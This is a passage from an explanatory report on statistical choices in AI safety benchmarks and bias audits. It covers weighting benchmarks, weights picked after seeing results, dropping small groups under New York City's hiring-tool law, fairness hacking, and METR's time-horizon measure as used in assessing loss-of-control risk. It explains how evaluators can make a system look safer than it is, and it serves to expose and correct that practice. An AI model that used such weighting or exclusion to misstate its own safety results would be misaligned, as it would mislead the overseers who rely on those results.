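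The study covers only bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals, not dangerous capabilities or deception. The scaffolds were simple and built for the experiment, and ReAct had no access to outside information, so its small effect may not carry over to commercial agents. Anthropic used an earlier model to write the sycophancy questions, and this could help or hinder Opus 4.6.

Opus 4.6 was also the main model that Gringras used to build the evaluation software. Every model went through the same prompts and scoring rules, but leaving Opus out of the average removes only its scores, not any influence it had on how the software treats the other five models. Even a software decision that looks minor could change a model's scores a lot. For example, Llama 4 tends to reason at length before answering, so the scoring program takes the last valid answer in a response instead of the first. That rule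 raised Llama 4's accuracy in one BBQ test from 76.7% to 93.0%.

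## Weighting several benchmarks into one safety score

Aggregation weights set how much each benchmark, task or group counts in a combined score. Some of the 18 versions in Gringras's main curve left out a whole benchmark, which is the same as giving it a weight of zero. An analyst can set weights anywhere from zero to 100%, which allows far more freedom than choosing which benchmarks to include.

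### The map-reduce effect under four sets of weights

Under the map-reduce scaffold, Gringras found that the share of safe answers fell by 19.35 points on TruthfulQA and by 8.31 on BBQ. It rose by 0.24 points on the sycophancy questions and by 6.68 on the refusal benchmark, which combines XSTest and OR-Bench. These figures use only the questions that a model answered both directly and through the scaffold, so they differ slightly from the unmatched ones. The combined effect is each change multiplied by its weight, added up:

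| Weights | BBQ | TruthfulQA | Sycophancy | Refusal | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By number of questions | 31% | 31% | 19% | 19% | −7.3 points |
| Equal | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | −5.2 points |
| Chosen to give zero | 10% | 10% | 40% | 40% | 0.0 points |
| Chosen to reverse the effect | 10% | 10% | 20% | 60% | +1.3 points |

Each row's weights imply a judgement about which harms matter. In the first row, TruthfulQA counts 1.6 times as much as sycophancy only because Gringras used all 817 of its questions and sampled 500 from each of the other benchmarks. Equal weights treat a one-point loss as equally serious on every benchmark. In the third row, one point of sycophancy or refusal errors counts as much as four points of biased or false answers. A developer could defend that for a writing assistant whose users mind flattery and needless refusals more than mistakes about trivia.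 The last row gives refusal behaviour six times the weight of bias or truthfulness.

The refusal benchmark is itself weighted toward harmless requests that the model should answer, which make up 375 of its 500 prompts. Over-refusal fell by 13.7 points under map-reduce. Because this applies to three-quarters of the prompts, it would raise the score by about 10 points, more than the whole gain. The models must therefore have refused fewer of the harmful requests. Llama 4's refusal rate on those fell from 94.4% to 83.2%. Weights that make map-reduce appear to do no harm thus let fewer refusals of harmless requests offset more false answers and more help with harmful requests.

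One principled way to set weights is by expected harm, which is how often a product will receive each kind of request multiplied by how serious a failure would be. If users ask factual questions 50 times as often as questions that invite stereotypes, but a stereotyped answer does ten times the damage, TruthfulQA should count five times as much as BBQ. Both numbers are debatable, but the developer can estimate them before running any benchmark. Weighting by statistical precision would give BBQ about half the weight and an effect of roughly −8 points, but it has no such justification, because measuring a harm more precisely doesn't make it more serious.

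Equally weighted benchmarks can also differ in how much they affect the ranking of models. With direct prompting, the best and worst models differ by 38.0 points on sycophancy but by only 6.6 on BBQ. At a weight of 25% each, sycophancy can account for a gap of up to 9.5 points between two models' combined scores, and BBQ for less than 2.

### Choosing the weights after seeing the results

Suppose a developer wants to show that a change made a model safer. Let xᵢ be the estimated improvement on benchmark i, σᵢ its standard error and zᵢ = xᵢ/σᵢ the standardised effect. If the benchmarks are independent, a combined score with weights wᵢ has

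z = Σwᵢxᵢ / √(Σwᵢ²σᵢ²) = Σaᵢzᵢ / √(Σaᵢ²), where aᵢ = wᵢσᵢ

With weights fixed in advance and no true effect, z exceeds 1.96 in 2.5% of studies. A developer who chooses the weights afterwards can do much better. A benchmark with a negative zᵢ only lowers the score, so it gets a weight of zero. For the rest, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that Σaᵢzᵢ can't exceed √(Σaᵢ²) × √(Σzᵢ²), and it reaches that limit when each aᵢ is proportional to zᵢ. The largest attainable score is therefore

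z_max = √(Σ max(zᵢ, 0)²)

If every zᵢ is negative, the formula gives zero, and no weights can produce an apparent improvement.

For example, suppose the four standardised effects are 1.3, 1.1, 1.0 and −0.5, with equal standard errors. None is significant alone, and equal weights give a combined z of 1.45. Weights of 38%, 32%, 29% and zero give 1.97, which is just significant. The first three weights don't look suspicious, so the developer would only have to justify dropping the fourth benchmark.

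To find how often this works when there is no true effect, count the positive results. Each zᵢ is positive half the time, so the number of positive ones, j, follows the same distribution as the number of heads in four coin tosses. The sum of their squares follows a chi-squared distribution with j degrees of freedom. The developer succeeds when that sum exceeds 1.96², or 3.84:

| Positive effects | How often this happens | Chance that z_max exceeds 1.96 |
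|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 0% |
| 1 | 4/16 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 6/16 | 14.6% |
| 3 | 4/16 | 27.9% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 42.8% |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives 16.4%, more than six times the nominal 2.5%. The formula gives the best weights directly, so the developer doesn't need extra data or several tests.

Hiding a loss is easier. If one effect is positive and another is negative, some set of weights makes the combined effect exactly zero. With four independent benchmarks and no true effects, the signs are mixed 87.5% of the time. Large samples don't prevent this. In Gringras's study, the TruthfulQA loss under map-reduce is about 26 standard errors from zero, but the 10/10/40/40 weights still cancel it.

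### A critical value for all weights at once

The developer can correct for this freedom by comparing the combined score with a higher critical value. If z_max itself exceeds that value in only 2.5% of studies with no true effect, then no choice of non-negative weights can produce a higher false-positive rate. Solving the same sum for a total of 2.5% gives:

| Independent benchmarks | False positives at 1.96 with free weights | Corrected critical value |
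|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 1.96 |
| 2 | 6.2% | 2.35 |
| 4 | 16.4% | 2.83 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.46 |

The distribution behind the table is chi-bar-squared, a mixture of chi-squared distributions. Cohen, Olson and Fogarty (2018), in *Multivariate one-sided testing in matched observational studies as an adversarial game*, use it for a similar problem. In their setup, a researcher expects a treatment to affect several outcomes in known directions and chooses the best weights for those outcomes, while an imagined critic chooses the hidden bias that would most weaken the result. If negative weights were also allowed, four benchmarks would need a critical value of 3.34. When the benchmarks' errors are positively correlated, the choice of weights makes less difference, so 2.83 is stricter than necessary.

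Leaving the weights open can be worth the higher threshold. Suppose a change truly improves one of four benchmarks by four standard errors and does not affect the others. An equally weighted score has an average z of 2 and is significant in about 52% of studies. With the best weights and the corrected threshold, the developer detects the improvement in at least 88%. If the change instead improves each benchmark by 1.5 standard errors, a score with equal weights fixed in advance is significant in 85% of studies, but the same score exceeds the corrected threshold in only 57%.

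A significant result under freely chosen weights also supports only the claim that at least one benchmark improved, not that the model became safer overall. Testing each benchmark separately with a Bonferroni correction needs a critical value of only 2.50, and it identifies which one improved. Cohen and colleagues get similar detail by following their combined test with a sequence of tests on smaller sets of outcomes.

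Gringras's published intervals imply that the best weights for ReAct would give a z of about 1.6, so no weighting makes ReAct look like a significant improvement. For map-reduce, the best weights give a z of about 6.6 in favour of the scaffold, and the worst give about 31 against it. Both are far beyond the corrected value of 2.83. The correction protects against chance findings, but map-reduce really did raise one score and lower two others. Whether that is an improvement overall depends on the weights, so collecting more data can't settle the question.

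### How reliable the combined score is

A combined score is more useful if models would rank similarly on a different but comparable set of benchmarks. Gringras estimated this with a generalizability coefficient, G, which is the share of the variation in models' average scores that reflects lasting differences between the models rather than the particular benchmarks and scaffolds in the study. A value of 1 would mean that changing the benchmarks and scaffolds would not change the ranking, and 0 would mean that the ranking depends entirely on them.

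The estimate was 0.251, so only about a quarter of the variation reflected the models themselves. The models' underlying averages have an estimated standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points, and the choice of benchmarks and scaffolds adds an error of about 4.5 points. Most of that error arises because a model that does well on one benchmark may do badly on another.

The 95% interval runs from 0.000 to 0.879, so the data are compatible with anything from a worthless score to a very good one. The interval is this wide mainly because the calculation uses only five models, since Gemini had no valid sycophancy results. The estimate also depends on analytic choices. It rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, is 0.37 with a method that can include Gemini, and was zero in the data before exclusions. The intervals for these three estimates also include zero.

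Gringras treats the pooled score only as a summary because of this uncertainty, but the uncertainty doesn't show that the score is unreliable. Adding benchmarks would help, though Gringras projects a G of only 0.51 for eight scaffolds and 12 benchmarks. A high G isn't enough on its own, because a suite of near-identical benchmarks would rank models consistently while measuring only one kind of safety.

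### Benchmarks that overlap

Benchmarks of general ability are often redundant. *BenchScope* (2026) analysed a public leaderboard that scored 4,576 models on six benchmarks, and found that the six scores carried only about 1.7 scores' worth of independent information. Two of the benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, ranked models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96, and removing MMLU-Pro lost almost no information.

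When benchmarks are weighted equally, listing one twice doubles its weight relative to the others. Gringras's refusal benchmark combines two published benchmarks, XSTest and OR-Bench, in equal parts. Listing them separately would raise the weight on refusal from 25% to 40% and shrink the equally weighted effect of map-reduce from −5.2 points to −2.8. Both analyses would use the same data, and both could accurately be described as weighting every benchmark equally.

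*Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) measured how far such repetition moves rankings, using developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 general benchmarks. Lin and Lin added four exact copies of one benchmark at a time. When all benchmarks had equal weight, models moved an average of 1.95 places. When benchmarks whose written descriptions resembled many others had less weight, the average fell to 0.63 places, although at least one model still moved 44 places.

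Their method did slightly worse than equal weights when only a quarter of the models with a score on the original benchmark also had scores on the copies. For a model with only the original score, that benchmark received a fraction of the weight intended for the whole group. Calculating the weights separately for each model, from the benchmarks it had scores on, fixed this and reduced the average movement to 0.15 places. The weights depend on the benchmarks' descriptions, not on scores, so an evaluator can commit to the rule before seeing results. But the method corrects only for repetition, so two benchmarks with unrelated descriptions get similar weights even if one concerns rude answers and the other weapons.

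### Benchmarks that pull in opposite directions

Safety benchmarks often have the opposite problem. *SSP-Bench* (2026) examined a safety score that averaged nine tests and found almost no correlation between it and the results of a newer benchmark. The correlation was 0.85 when the comparison used only the tests of whether models refuse harmful prompts. Some of the other tests ran a moderation classifier on the models' output. Models that refused nearly everything harmful gave the classifier little to flag and scored about 42% on one such test, so their high refusal scores and low classifier-based scores cancelled in the average. *SSP-Bench* recommends reporting refusal scores and classifier-based scores separately.

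Reversing a score so that all the benchmarks point the same way can also prevent cancellation. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), three refusal benchmarks had an average correlation of −0.18 with one another, which rose to 0.78 once one of them was reversed. A sample of 25 questions then recovered the full ranking with a correlation of 0.96 instead of 0.79. However, a consistent score built from refusal benchmarks may measure only how readily a model refuses. For a developer who wants a model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, these remain separate goals even after a score is reversed.

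Correlations from a few models are also unreliable for deciding which benchmarks to group together. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared models' resistance to harmful tasks on one agent benchmark with their ability to recognise harmless behaviour on another. The correlation was −0.64 among the first seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but +0.02 among 18 models.

Zhang and Hardt, whom Lin and Lin cite, described the general problem in 2024 as a trade-off between diversity and stability. The more a suite's benchmarks disagree about which models are best, the more the combined ranking moves after a small change to the suite. A suite of near-duplicate benchmarks gives a stable ranking but covers little. Safety evaluators usually want to cover many kinds of harm, so their rankings are likely to depend heavily on the weights.

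Weighting a benchmark also weights its grading method. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) found that the judge model, rubric and scale changed safety estimates more than the choice of prompts did. Two benchmarks that share a flawed judge can therefore agree because of the judge's errors, and averaging their scores won't remove those errors.

### Pooling different kinds of change

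Analysts also combine results across interventions, such as new prompts and new models. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, studies companies that want to release a change based on an offline evaluation, without a randomised test on real users. The company uses past changes that had both kinds of test to estimate how well the offline effect predicts the effect on users. It then releases a new change if the predicted risk that it does harm or has no benefit is low enough.

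That prediction can fail if the past changes were of different kinds. Schultzberg constructs two classes of change. Within each class, the offline effect and the effect on users each have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0. But one class averages −3 on both measures and the other averages +3. Pooling them adds 9 to each variance and to the covariance, so the squared correlation becomes 9²/(10 × 10), or 0.81. The evaluation distinguishes the two classes but doesn't predict which changes within a class will work.

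A second simulation imitated two classes of change, prompt tweaks and model swaps. The squared correlation between offline and user effects was 0.72 for prompt tweaks, 0.02 for model swaps, and 0.27 when the two were pooled. Schultzberg then applied the rule fitted to the pooled data to the model swaps, aiming for at most 5% of released changes to have no benefit or do harm. The rule released 9.8% of the swaps, and 10.6% of those were mistakes, about twice the target. A rule fitted to model swaps alone would have required an offline improvement of 13.5 points, and every swap would have gone to a test with users.

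The outcomes in Schultzberg's examples are commercial, but a developer who uses past benchmark results to skip a more expensive safety test makes the same inference. Schultzberg recommends defining the classes before estimating anything, then checking whether the relationship is the same in each. An analyst who defined the classes after seeing the results could group changes to make an evaluation look predictive. Separating the classes leaves less data in each. In Schultzberg's analysis of 183 headline experiments, individual classes had between 9 and 27 experiments, too few to establish whether the evaluation was predictive in any of them.

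### A single score or a minimum for each benchmark

Gringras proposes reporting a table with a safety rate for each benchmark and set-up, and no composite score. The table would also give the number of queries it takes to produce one extra unsafe answer. For map-reduce, that number is 14 on the pooled benchmarks, but 12 on BBQ and 5 on TruthfulQA. The 14 applies only to a product whose users send the four kinds of question in the same proportions as the study.

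But a decision to release a system is yes or no, so somebody has to turn the table into an answer. Without stated weights, decision-makers will weigh the benchmarks privately, and nobody can check whether they chose their weights before or after seeing the results. A fixed score is also better at detecting small losses spread over many benchmarks. If a change lowers each of four benchmarks by 1.5 standard errors, a separate test on each benchmark detects its loss only about a third of the time, while the equally weighted score detects the overall loss 85% of the time.

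The alternative is to set a minimum for each benchmark and require the system to meet all of them. This is equivalent to requiring a combined score to pass under every possible set of non-negative weights, since those include putting all the weight on the worst benchmark. Suppose a scaffold has to rule out a loss of 2 points, Gringras's equivalence margin, on every benchmark:

| Scaffold | Pooled effect | Benchmarks that fail |
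|---|---|---|
| ReAct | −0.8 | Refusal (−5.24) |
| Multi-agent | −0.8 | BBQ (−7.55) |
| Map-reduce | −7.3 | BBQ (−8.31), TruthfulQA (−19.35) |

All three scaffolds fail, although ReAct and multi-agent passed the pooled equivalence test.

Requiring a minimum on every benchmark controls false reassurance without a correction for multiple tests. A system that truly falls short on even one benchmark can pass overall only if it passes that benchmark's test by luck, which happens at most 5% of the time. But minimums cause more false alarms. If a safe system has a 90% chance of passing each of four independent tests, it passes all four only 66% of the time. To restore 90% overall, each test needs about 97.4% power, which takes roughly 50% more questions per benchmark. With 12 benchmarks and no extra questions, the safe system would pass all of them only 28% of the time, so adding redundant benchmarks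 has a drawback here too.

For a release decision, requiring a minimum score on each benchmark is usually better than using a weighted score, because few people would accept more help with dangerous requests in exchange for fewer needless refusals. Setting the minimums still requires judgements about harm, and a developer who sets them after seeing the results can put each one just below the system's score. Minimums also can't rank two systems that both pass. A score with weights fixed in advance can rank such systems and track gradual deterioration between releases, provided the evaluator also publishes the separate benchmark results.

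## Leaving small groups out of an audit

Leaving a group of people out of an audit gives that group a weight of zero, just as leaving a benchmark out of a combined score does for the benchmark. Removing a benchmark usually changes the score enough for someone to notice, but removing 30 people from an audit of 2,000 barely changes the overall result, even if the system treats those 30 much worse than everyone else. New York City's law on automated hiring tools lets auditors leave some small groups out of their main calculation and requires employers to publish the results.

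### The impact ratio and the 2% provision

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates in the city unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the auditor to calculate each group's impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who move forward, so if 40% of women and 50% of men move forward, the women's impact ratio is 0.8. For tools that score applicants, auditors use the share of each group scoring above the median in place of the selection rate. They calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for 14 combinations of the two.

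US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The city requires employers to publish their ratios but doesn't set a minimum.

The law calls for testing the effect on "any" of the federal race and sex categories and makes no exception for small ones. According to the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, commenters on a draft of the rule, including the auditing firm Holistic AI, raised the problem of small samples. The final rule lets an auditor leave a category out of the impact ratio calculations if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The auditor must justify the exclusion and still publish the group's size and selection rate. *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023) describes the provision as consistent with federal guidelines on employee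 selection.

The final rule includes an invented audit of 2,571 applicants. Three of the 14 combined categories are below 2%:

| Category | Applicants | Share of data | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men (most selected) | 412 | 16% | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women | 32 | 1.2% | 46.9% | 0.898 |
| Native American or Alaska Native men | 24 | 0.9% | 45.8% | 0.878 |
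| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 0.7% | 41.2% | 0.789 |

The last ratio is the only one of the 14 below 0.8, and the auditor may leave it out. Leaving it out has a fair statistical justification, because the tool selected 7 of the 17 women, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. But excluding a small category is optional, so an auditor who has seen the results could drop this one and keep the other two. The required disclosure still lets a reader calculate the ratio by dividing 41.2% by 52.2%, though someone scanning the column of ratios would see nothing below 0.8.

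A percentage is also a poor measure of whether a group is too small to analyse. The rule's second example has 168 applicants, four of whom are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. Since they make up 2.4% of the data, the auditor has to report a ratio for them. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, the same rule would let the auditor leave out a group of 1,900.

### Published audits and the Comptroller's review

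In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They report that the 2% provision often led auditors to omit ratios for Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. They also cite an earlier study by Wright and colleagues, in which 20% of 386 impact ratio entries from 13 audit reports had missing information, mainly for Indigenous groups.

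Excluding a small group can also change the other groups' ratios. One audit appears to have chosen its comparison group only from categories above 2%. Suppose a tool selects 60% of a very small group, 50% of the largest group and 42% of a third. The third group's ratio is 0.70 if the small group is the comparison group and 0.84 if the small group is excluded.

Audits often leave out more applicants because their race or sex is unknown than because their group is small. The city's first example leaves out 250 applicants of unknown race or sex, compared with 73 people in the three small categories. Of the published audits, 83% were missing race or sex data for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption that every applicant with missing data belonged to the group in question. The figure was 28% when they assumed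 instead that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, want the city to remove the 2% provision. They work for Eticas, which sells auditing software. They report that auditors justify exclusions by saying the groups are too small for meaningful analysis. Their census figures show that Native American, Pacific Islander and multiracial New Yorkers all fall below 2% of the city's population when each group is divided by sex. Multiracial residents make up more than 3% before that division, so an auditor who uses finer categories can exclude more people. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino say the law "systematically excludes" these communities, which is too strong, because auditors can choose to include them.

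The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm DCI Consulting conducts such audits, say in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. The city agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to investigate all the potential violations. In August, Cunningham and Witt (2026) listed the Comptroller's report among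 three notable developments in employment AI law.

Stricter enforcement could make auditors publish the justifications and selection rates that the rule requires, but not the missing ratios, because leaving those out is legal.

### A group of 30 among 2,000

Suppose an auditor tests a system on 2,000 people, 30 of whom belong to a small group. The system fails 6 of the 30, or 20%, and 79 of the other 1,970, or 4.0%. The group is 1.5% of the data, so the auditor could exclude it under a rule that allows leaving out groups that make up less than 2%.

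| | Failures | Failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 6 of 30 | 20.0% | 9.5% to 37.3% |
| Everyone else | 79 of 1,970 | 4.0% | 3.2% to 5.0% |
| Everyone | 85 of 2,000 | 4.25% | 3.5% to 5.2% |

These are Wilson intervals, which are more reliable for small samples than intervals from the usual formula. Dropping the group lowers the overall failure rate only from 4.25% to 4.01%, but it removes a fivefold disparity from the audit.

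The small group's interval is wide, but even its lower end is nearly twice the upper end for everyone else. If the group's true failure rate were 4%, six or more failures would occur in only about one in 1,000 samples. Even after a Bonferroni correction for 14 groups, the p-value would be below 2%. "Too small for meaningful analysis" would therefore be a bad reason to drop this group. The phrase would be a reasonable description of the 17 women in the city's example, because the 95% interval for their selection rate is 22% to 64%, which would put their impact ratio anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.2.

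The impact ratio could fail to show the disparity even if the auditor kept the group. The system succeeds for 80% of the small group and 96% of everyone else, so the ratio is 80 ÷ 96, or 0.83, which passes the four-fifths rule. A ratio of success rates is insensitive to differences in failure rates when most people succeed, so an auditor who cares about failures should compare failure rates.

### Minimum sizes and choices made after the results

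An auditor who decides in advance to report only groups of at least 50 people will leave out this group of 30. The auditor would do so whether the system failed all of them or none, so the rule doesn't favour good results over bad ones. The estimates for the remaining groups are as accurate as they would be without the rule. The rule can still make the system look better than it is if small groups tend to have higher failure rates, for example because the developer had little data on them. Readers can allow for this if the auditor lists the groups that fell below the minimum.

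Dropping groups after seeing their results biases the comparison. Suppose an audit covers ten small groups of 30 people, each with a true failure rate of 8%, and a majority group with a rate of 4%. The auditor drops any small group with four or more failures as an outlier. On average, this removes about two of the ten groups, and the remaining ones have an average failure rate of 6.0%. The apparent gap between the small groups and the majority falls from 4 percentage points to 2. An auditor who wanted to make the system look unfair could instead drop the small groups with the fewest failures.

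Merging groups can hide a disparity without removing anyone from the audit. Suppose the auditor combines the group of 30 with another group of 170, in which the system failed 7 people. The merged "other" category has 13 failures in 200, or 6.5%, with an interval from 3.8% to 10.8%. The remaining 1,800 people have a failure rate of 4.0%, which lies inside that interval, so the auditor could report no clear difference.

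Merging can be useful if the auditor plans it in advance and also reports the separate groups. In the example with ten small groups, each group alone would usually be too small to show that its failure rate is above 4%. Together they would average 24 failures in 300, and the interval for 24 failures runs from 5.4% to 11.6%. Merging would reveal a problem the groups share, but would not help if only one had a high failure rate.

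### How researchers handle small groups

Researchers who study fairness in machine learning often exclude small groups too. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, examined 280 experiments in 142 publications. In one case study, they looked at how researchers used COMPAS, a dataset of risk scores that a US court system assigned to people in a Florida county. The dataset has six racial categories. Of 69 publications that used it, 59 gave enough information to trace what happened to them:

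| Treatment of racial categories | Publications |
|---|---|
| Kept all six | 1 |
| Dropped some people | 38 |
| Merged some categories | 20 |

Only two groups remained in 53 of the 59. Apart from the one publication that kept everything, none treated Asian or Native American people as separate groups. Simson and colleagues suspect that convenience explains much of this, because many fairness methods are easier to use and compare with two groups. Omitting people for convenience is different from doing so to hide a bad result, but either way the analysis doesn't cover them. The publications date from 2021 or earlier, though a check of papers from 2023 found largely similar practices.

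Their second case study used data from a Portuguese bank's telephone marketing. Nine articles had prepared the data in seven ways, which differed in the version of the dataset, the protected characteristic and how people were grouped. Simson and colleagues trained 13 models on the data prepared each way and ranked them by accuracy and fairness. The accuracy rankings were fairly stable, with an average correlation of 0.75 between preparations. The average correlation for fairness was 0.04, so the fairness ranking under one preparation was almost no help in predicting the ranking under another.

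### Fairness hacking

In that study the models were retrained each time. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, also kept the model and its predictions fixed and changed only the evaluation. Their models predicted whether low-income Americans had public health insurance. The fairness measure, equalized odds difference, compares racial groups on two rates: how often the model correctly predicts coverage for people who have it, and how often it wrongly predicts coverage for people who don't. The score is the larger of the two gaps between groups, from 0 (no gap) to 1.

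They ran a multiverse analysis with three choices:

- compare every racial group separately, or compare the majority with everyone else combined
- keep small groups in the test data, or drop them
- use the full test data, or one of six subsets, such as Los Angeles or US citizens only

This gives 2 × 2 × 7, or 28, evaluations of each model. For 94.51% of 61,440 models, the highest and lowest scores were at least 0.9 apart. For 5.80%, the lowest score was 0 and the highest was 1. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 under the standard evaluation and a perfect 0 under another.

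Simson and colleagues call the deliberate use of this freedom "fairness hacking", by analogy with searching for significant p-values. Meding and Hagendorff had earlier used the same term for calculating several fairness measures and reporting only the best. Gerchick and colleagues raise a similar concern about "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors select data or models that give more favourable numbers.

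When the analyst compares groups separately, the score is the largest gap between any two of them, and some of the groups were tiny. The smallest made up about 0.01% of the training data. If only one person in a group has public insurance, the model's success rate for that group must be 0% or 100%, so a gap near 1 can arise by chance. The large spread in scores therefore doesn't show that the models were very unfair and that the favourable evaluations concealed it. Merging the groups removes this noise along with any real disparity, so a reader who sees a score of 0.9 or 0 needs to know how many people it is based on.

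### Noise, privacy and false alarms

The same problem gives auditors a legitimate reason to be cautious about small groups. Suppose an audit includes ten groups of 30 people, all with a true failure rate of 4%, and the auditor flags any group with an observed failure rate of 10% or more. Each group has a 12% chance of a false alarm, and the chance of at least one across the ten groups is 71%. A developer could spend months trying to fix a disparity that doesn't exist.

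Requiring four failures instead of three to flag a group would lower the false-alarm rate for each group to about 3%. The audit would then flag 88% of groups with a true failure rate of 20%, but only 35% of those with a true rate of 10%. An audit with 30 people per group can therefore find very large disparities but will miss many moderate ones, while an audit that leaves the group out will miss both.

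Privacy is another good reason to leave out small groups. If an auditor reports that a tool rejected 100% of a three-person group, anyone who knows who was in the group learns that each of them was rejected. A minimum number of people, fixed in advance, protects against this better than a minimum percentage. The city's 2% provision doesn't protect against it, because the auditor still has to publish the excluded group's size and selection rate.

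### Partial pooling with the same numbers

Auditors can keep a small group in the analysis and still allow for noise, most simply by reporting its rate with an interval, as in the table for the 2,000 people. Simson, Fabris and Kern recommend that fairness evaluations convey this uncertainty for small groups. An interval shows that the group's true failure rate could be 10% or 35%, but the estimate in the middle is still based on only 30 people.

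Partial pooling estimates the groups jointly, so that noisy group estimates are pulled towards the overall mean. One version works as if each group also contained some imaginary people who fail at the overall rate. If *K* is the number of imaginary people, the estimate for the small group is

(6 + *K* × 0.0425) / (30 + *K*)

With *K* = 30, this gives 7.275/60, or 12.1%. The same calculation for the other 1,970 people leaves their rate at 4.0%, because adding 30 imaginary people barely changes the rate in a group that large.

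| Method | Estimate for the small group | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 20.0% | 9.5% to 37.3% |
| Partial pooling, *K* = 30 | 12.1% | 5% to 21% |
| Partial pooling, *K* = 100 | 7.9% | 4% to 13% |
| Complete pooling | 4.25% | 3.5% to 5.2% |

The right *K* depends on how much true failure rates vary between groups. A value of 30 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.6 percentage points between groups, and 100 to about 2.0. With many groups, the auditor can estimate this variation from how much more the observed rates differ than they would by chance. With only one small group and one large one, the data provide very little information about the variation, so the auditor would have to rely on earlier audits.

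The choice of *K* can determine the conclusion. If the system must have a failure rate below 8% in every group, the unpooled interval shows that it fails. With *K* = 30, the result is uncertain, and with *K* = 100, the estimate falls just below the limit. An auditor who picks *K* after seeing these results has as much freedom as one who drops the group, so the auditor needs to fix the method for setting *K* in advance.

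Partial pooling reduces the typical error across all groups, but like the shrinkage methods for combining human and automated grades, it can make the estimate worse for a group that really is unusual. If the true failure rate in the small group is 20%, pulling the estimate down to 12% or 8% makes the system look safer than it is. For a safety audit, it makes sense to publish the unpooled rate and interval next to the pooled estimate, and to treat a group like this one as a reason to collect more data.

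Hiring auditors can't create more applicants to enlarge a small group, but the city lets them combine data from several employers. This gives them larger groups but hides differences between employers. The city also lets them use test data if there isn't enough historical data. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit that had generated applicants' scores at random, which provides no information about the tool.

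Evaluators of language models can often solve this more easily by writing more prompts. If the small group is 30 prompts in a rarely used language, they can write 270 more. If the model failed 60 of the 300, the interval would narrow to between 15.9% and 24.9%. They would then have to weight the language by its share of real use when calculating the overall failure rate, because the extra prompts would otherwise raise that rate from 4.25% to 6.1%.

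## Modelling choices in METR's time horizon estimates

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, estimates how long a task an AI system can complete on its own. The best systems now complete most of METR's tasks, so their scores depend heavily on the few that take skilled people a working day or longer. This shortage of long tasks is harder to fix than having only 30 prompts in some language, since an evaluator can usually write more prompts. With so few long tasks, the estimates are sensitive to the statistical model that METR fits to the results.

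### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the task length at which METR predicts that an AI system will succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long people take, not how long the system works. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

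The 2026 version of the measure, Time Horizon 1.1, uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from about a second of human work to less than 30 hours. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt the task and uses the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts as the task's length, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For the rest, it relies mainly on an expert's estimate. Each AI system attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

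METR fits a logistic curve to these results. The predicted chance of success on a task that takes people time *t* is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, because p is one half when *t* equals *h*. The parameter β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. For each system, METR chooses the *h* and β that make its successes and failures most probable.

In March 2026, METR's estimate of *h* for Claude Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes, and its published figures imply a β of about 0.6. With these values, the curve predicts success on about 82% of one-hour tasks, 66% of four-hour tasks and 37% of 30-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or about 1 hour 10 minutes.

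A 50% chance of success at a given task length is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Why the measure matters for safety

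An AI system that can't complete long tasks is less able to carry out a long harmful plan without human help. METR says it tends to prioritise evaluations used to assess such autonomy risks. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes its assessment of whether GPT-5 or models soon after it could pose a risk of catastrophic loss of control, and a similar pre-release assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. An error in a time horizon estimate could lead to false reassurance if the estimate is too low, or a false alarm if it is too high.

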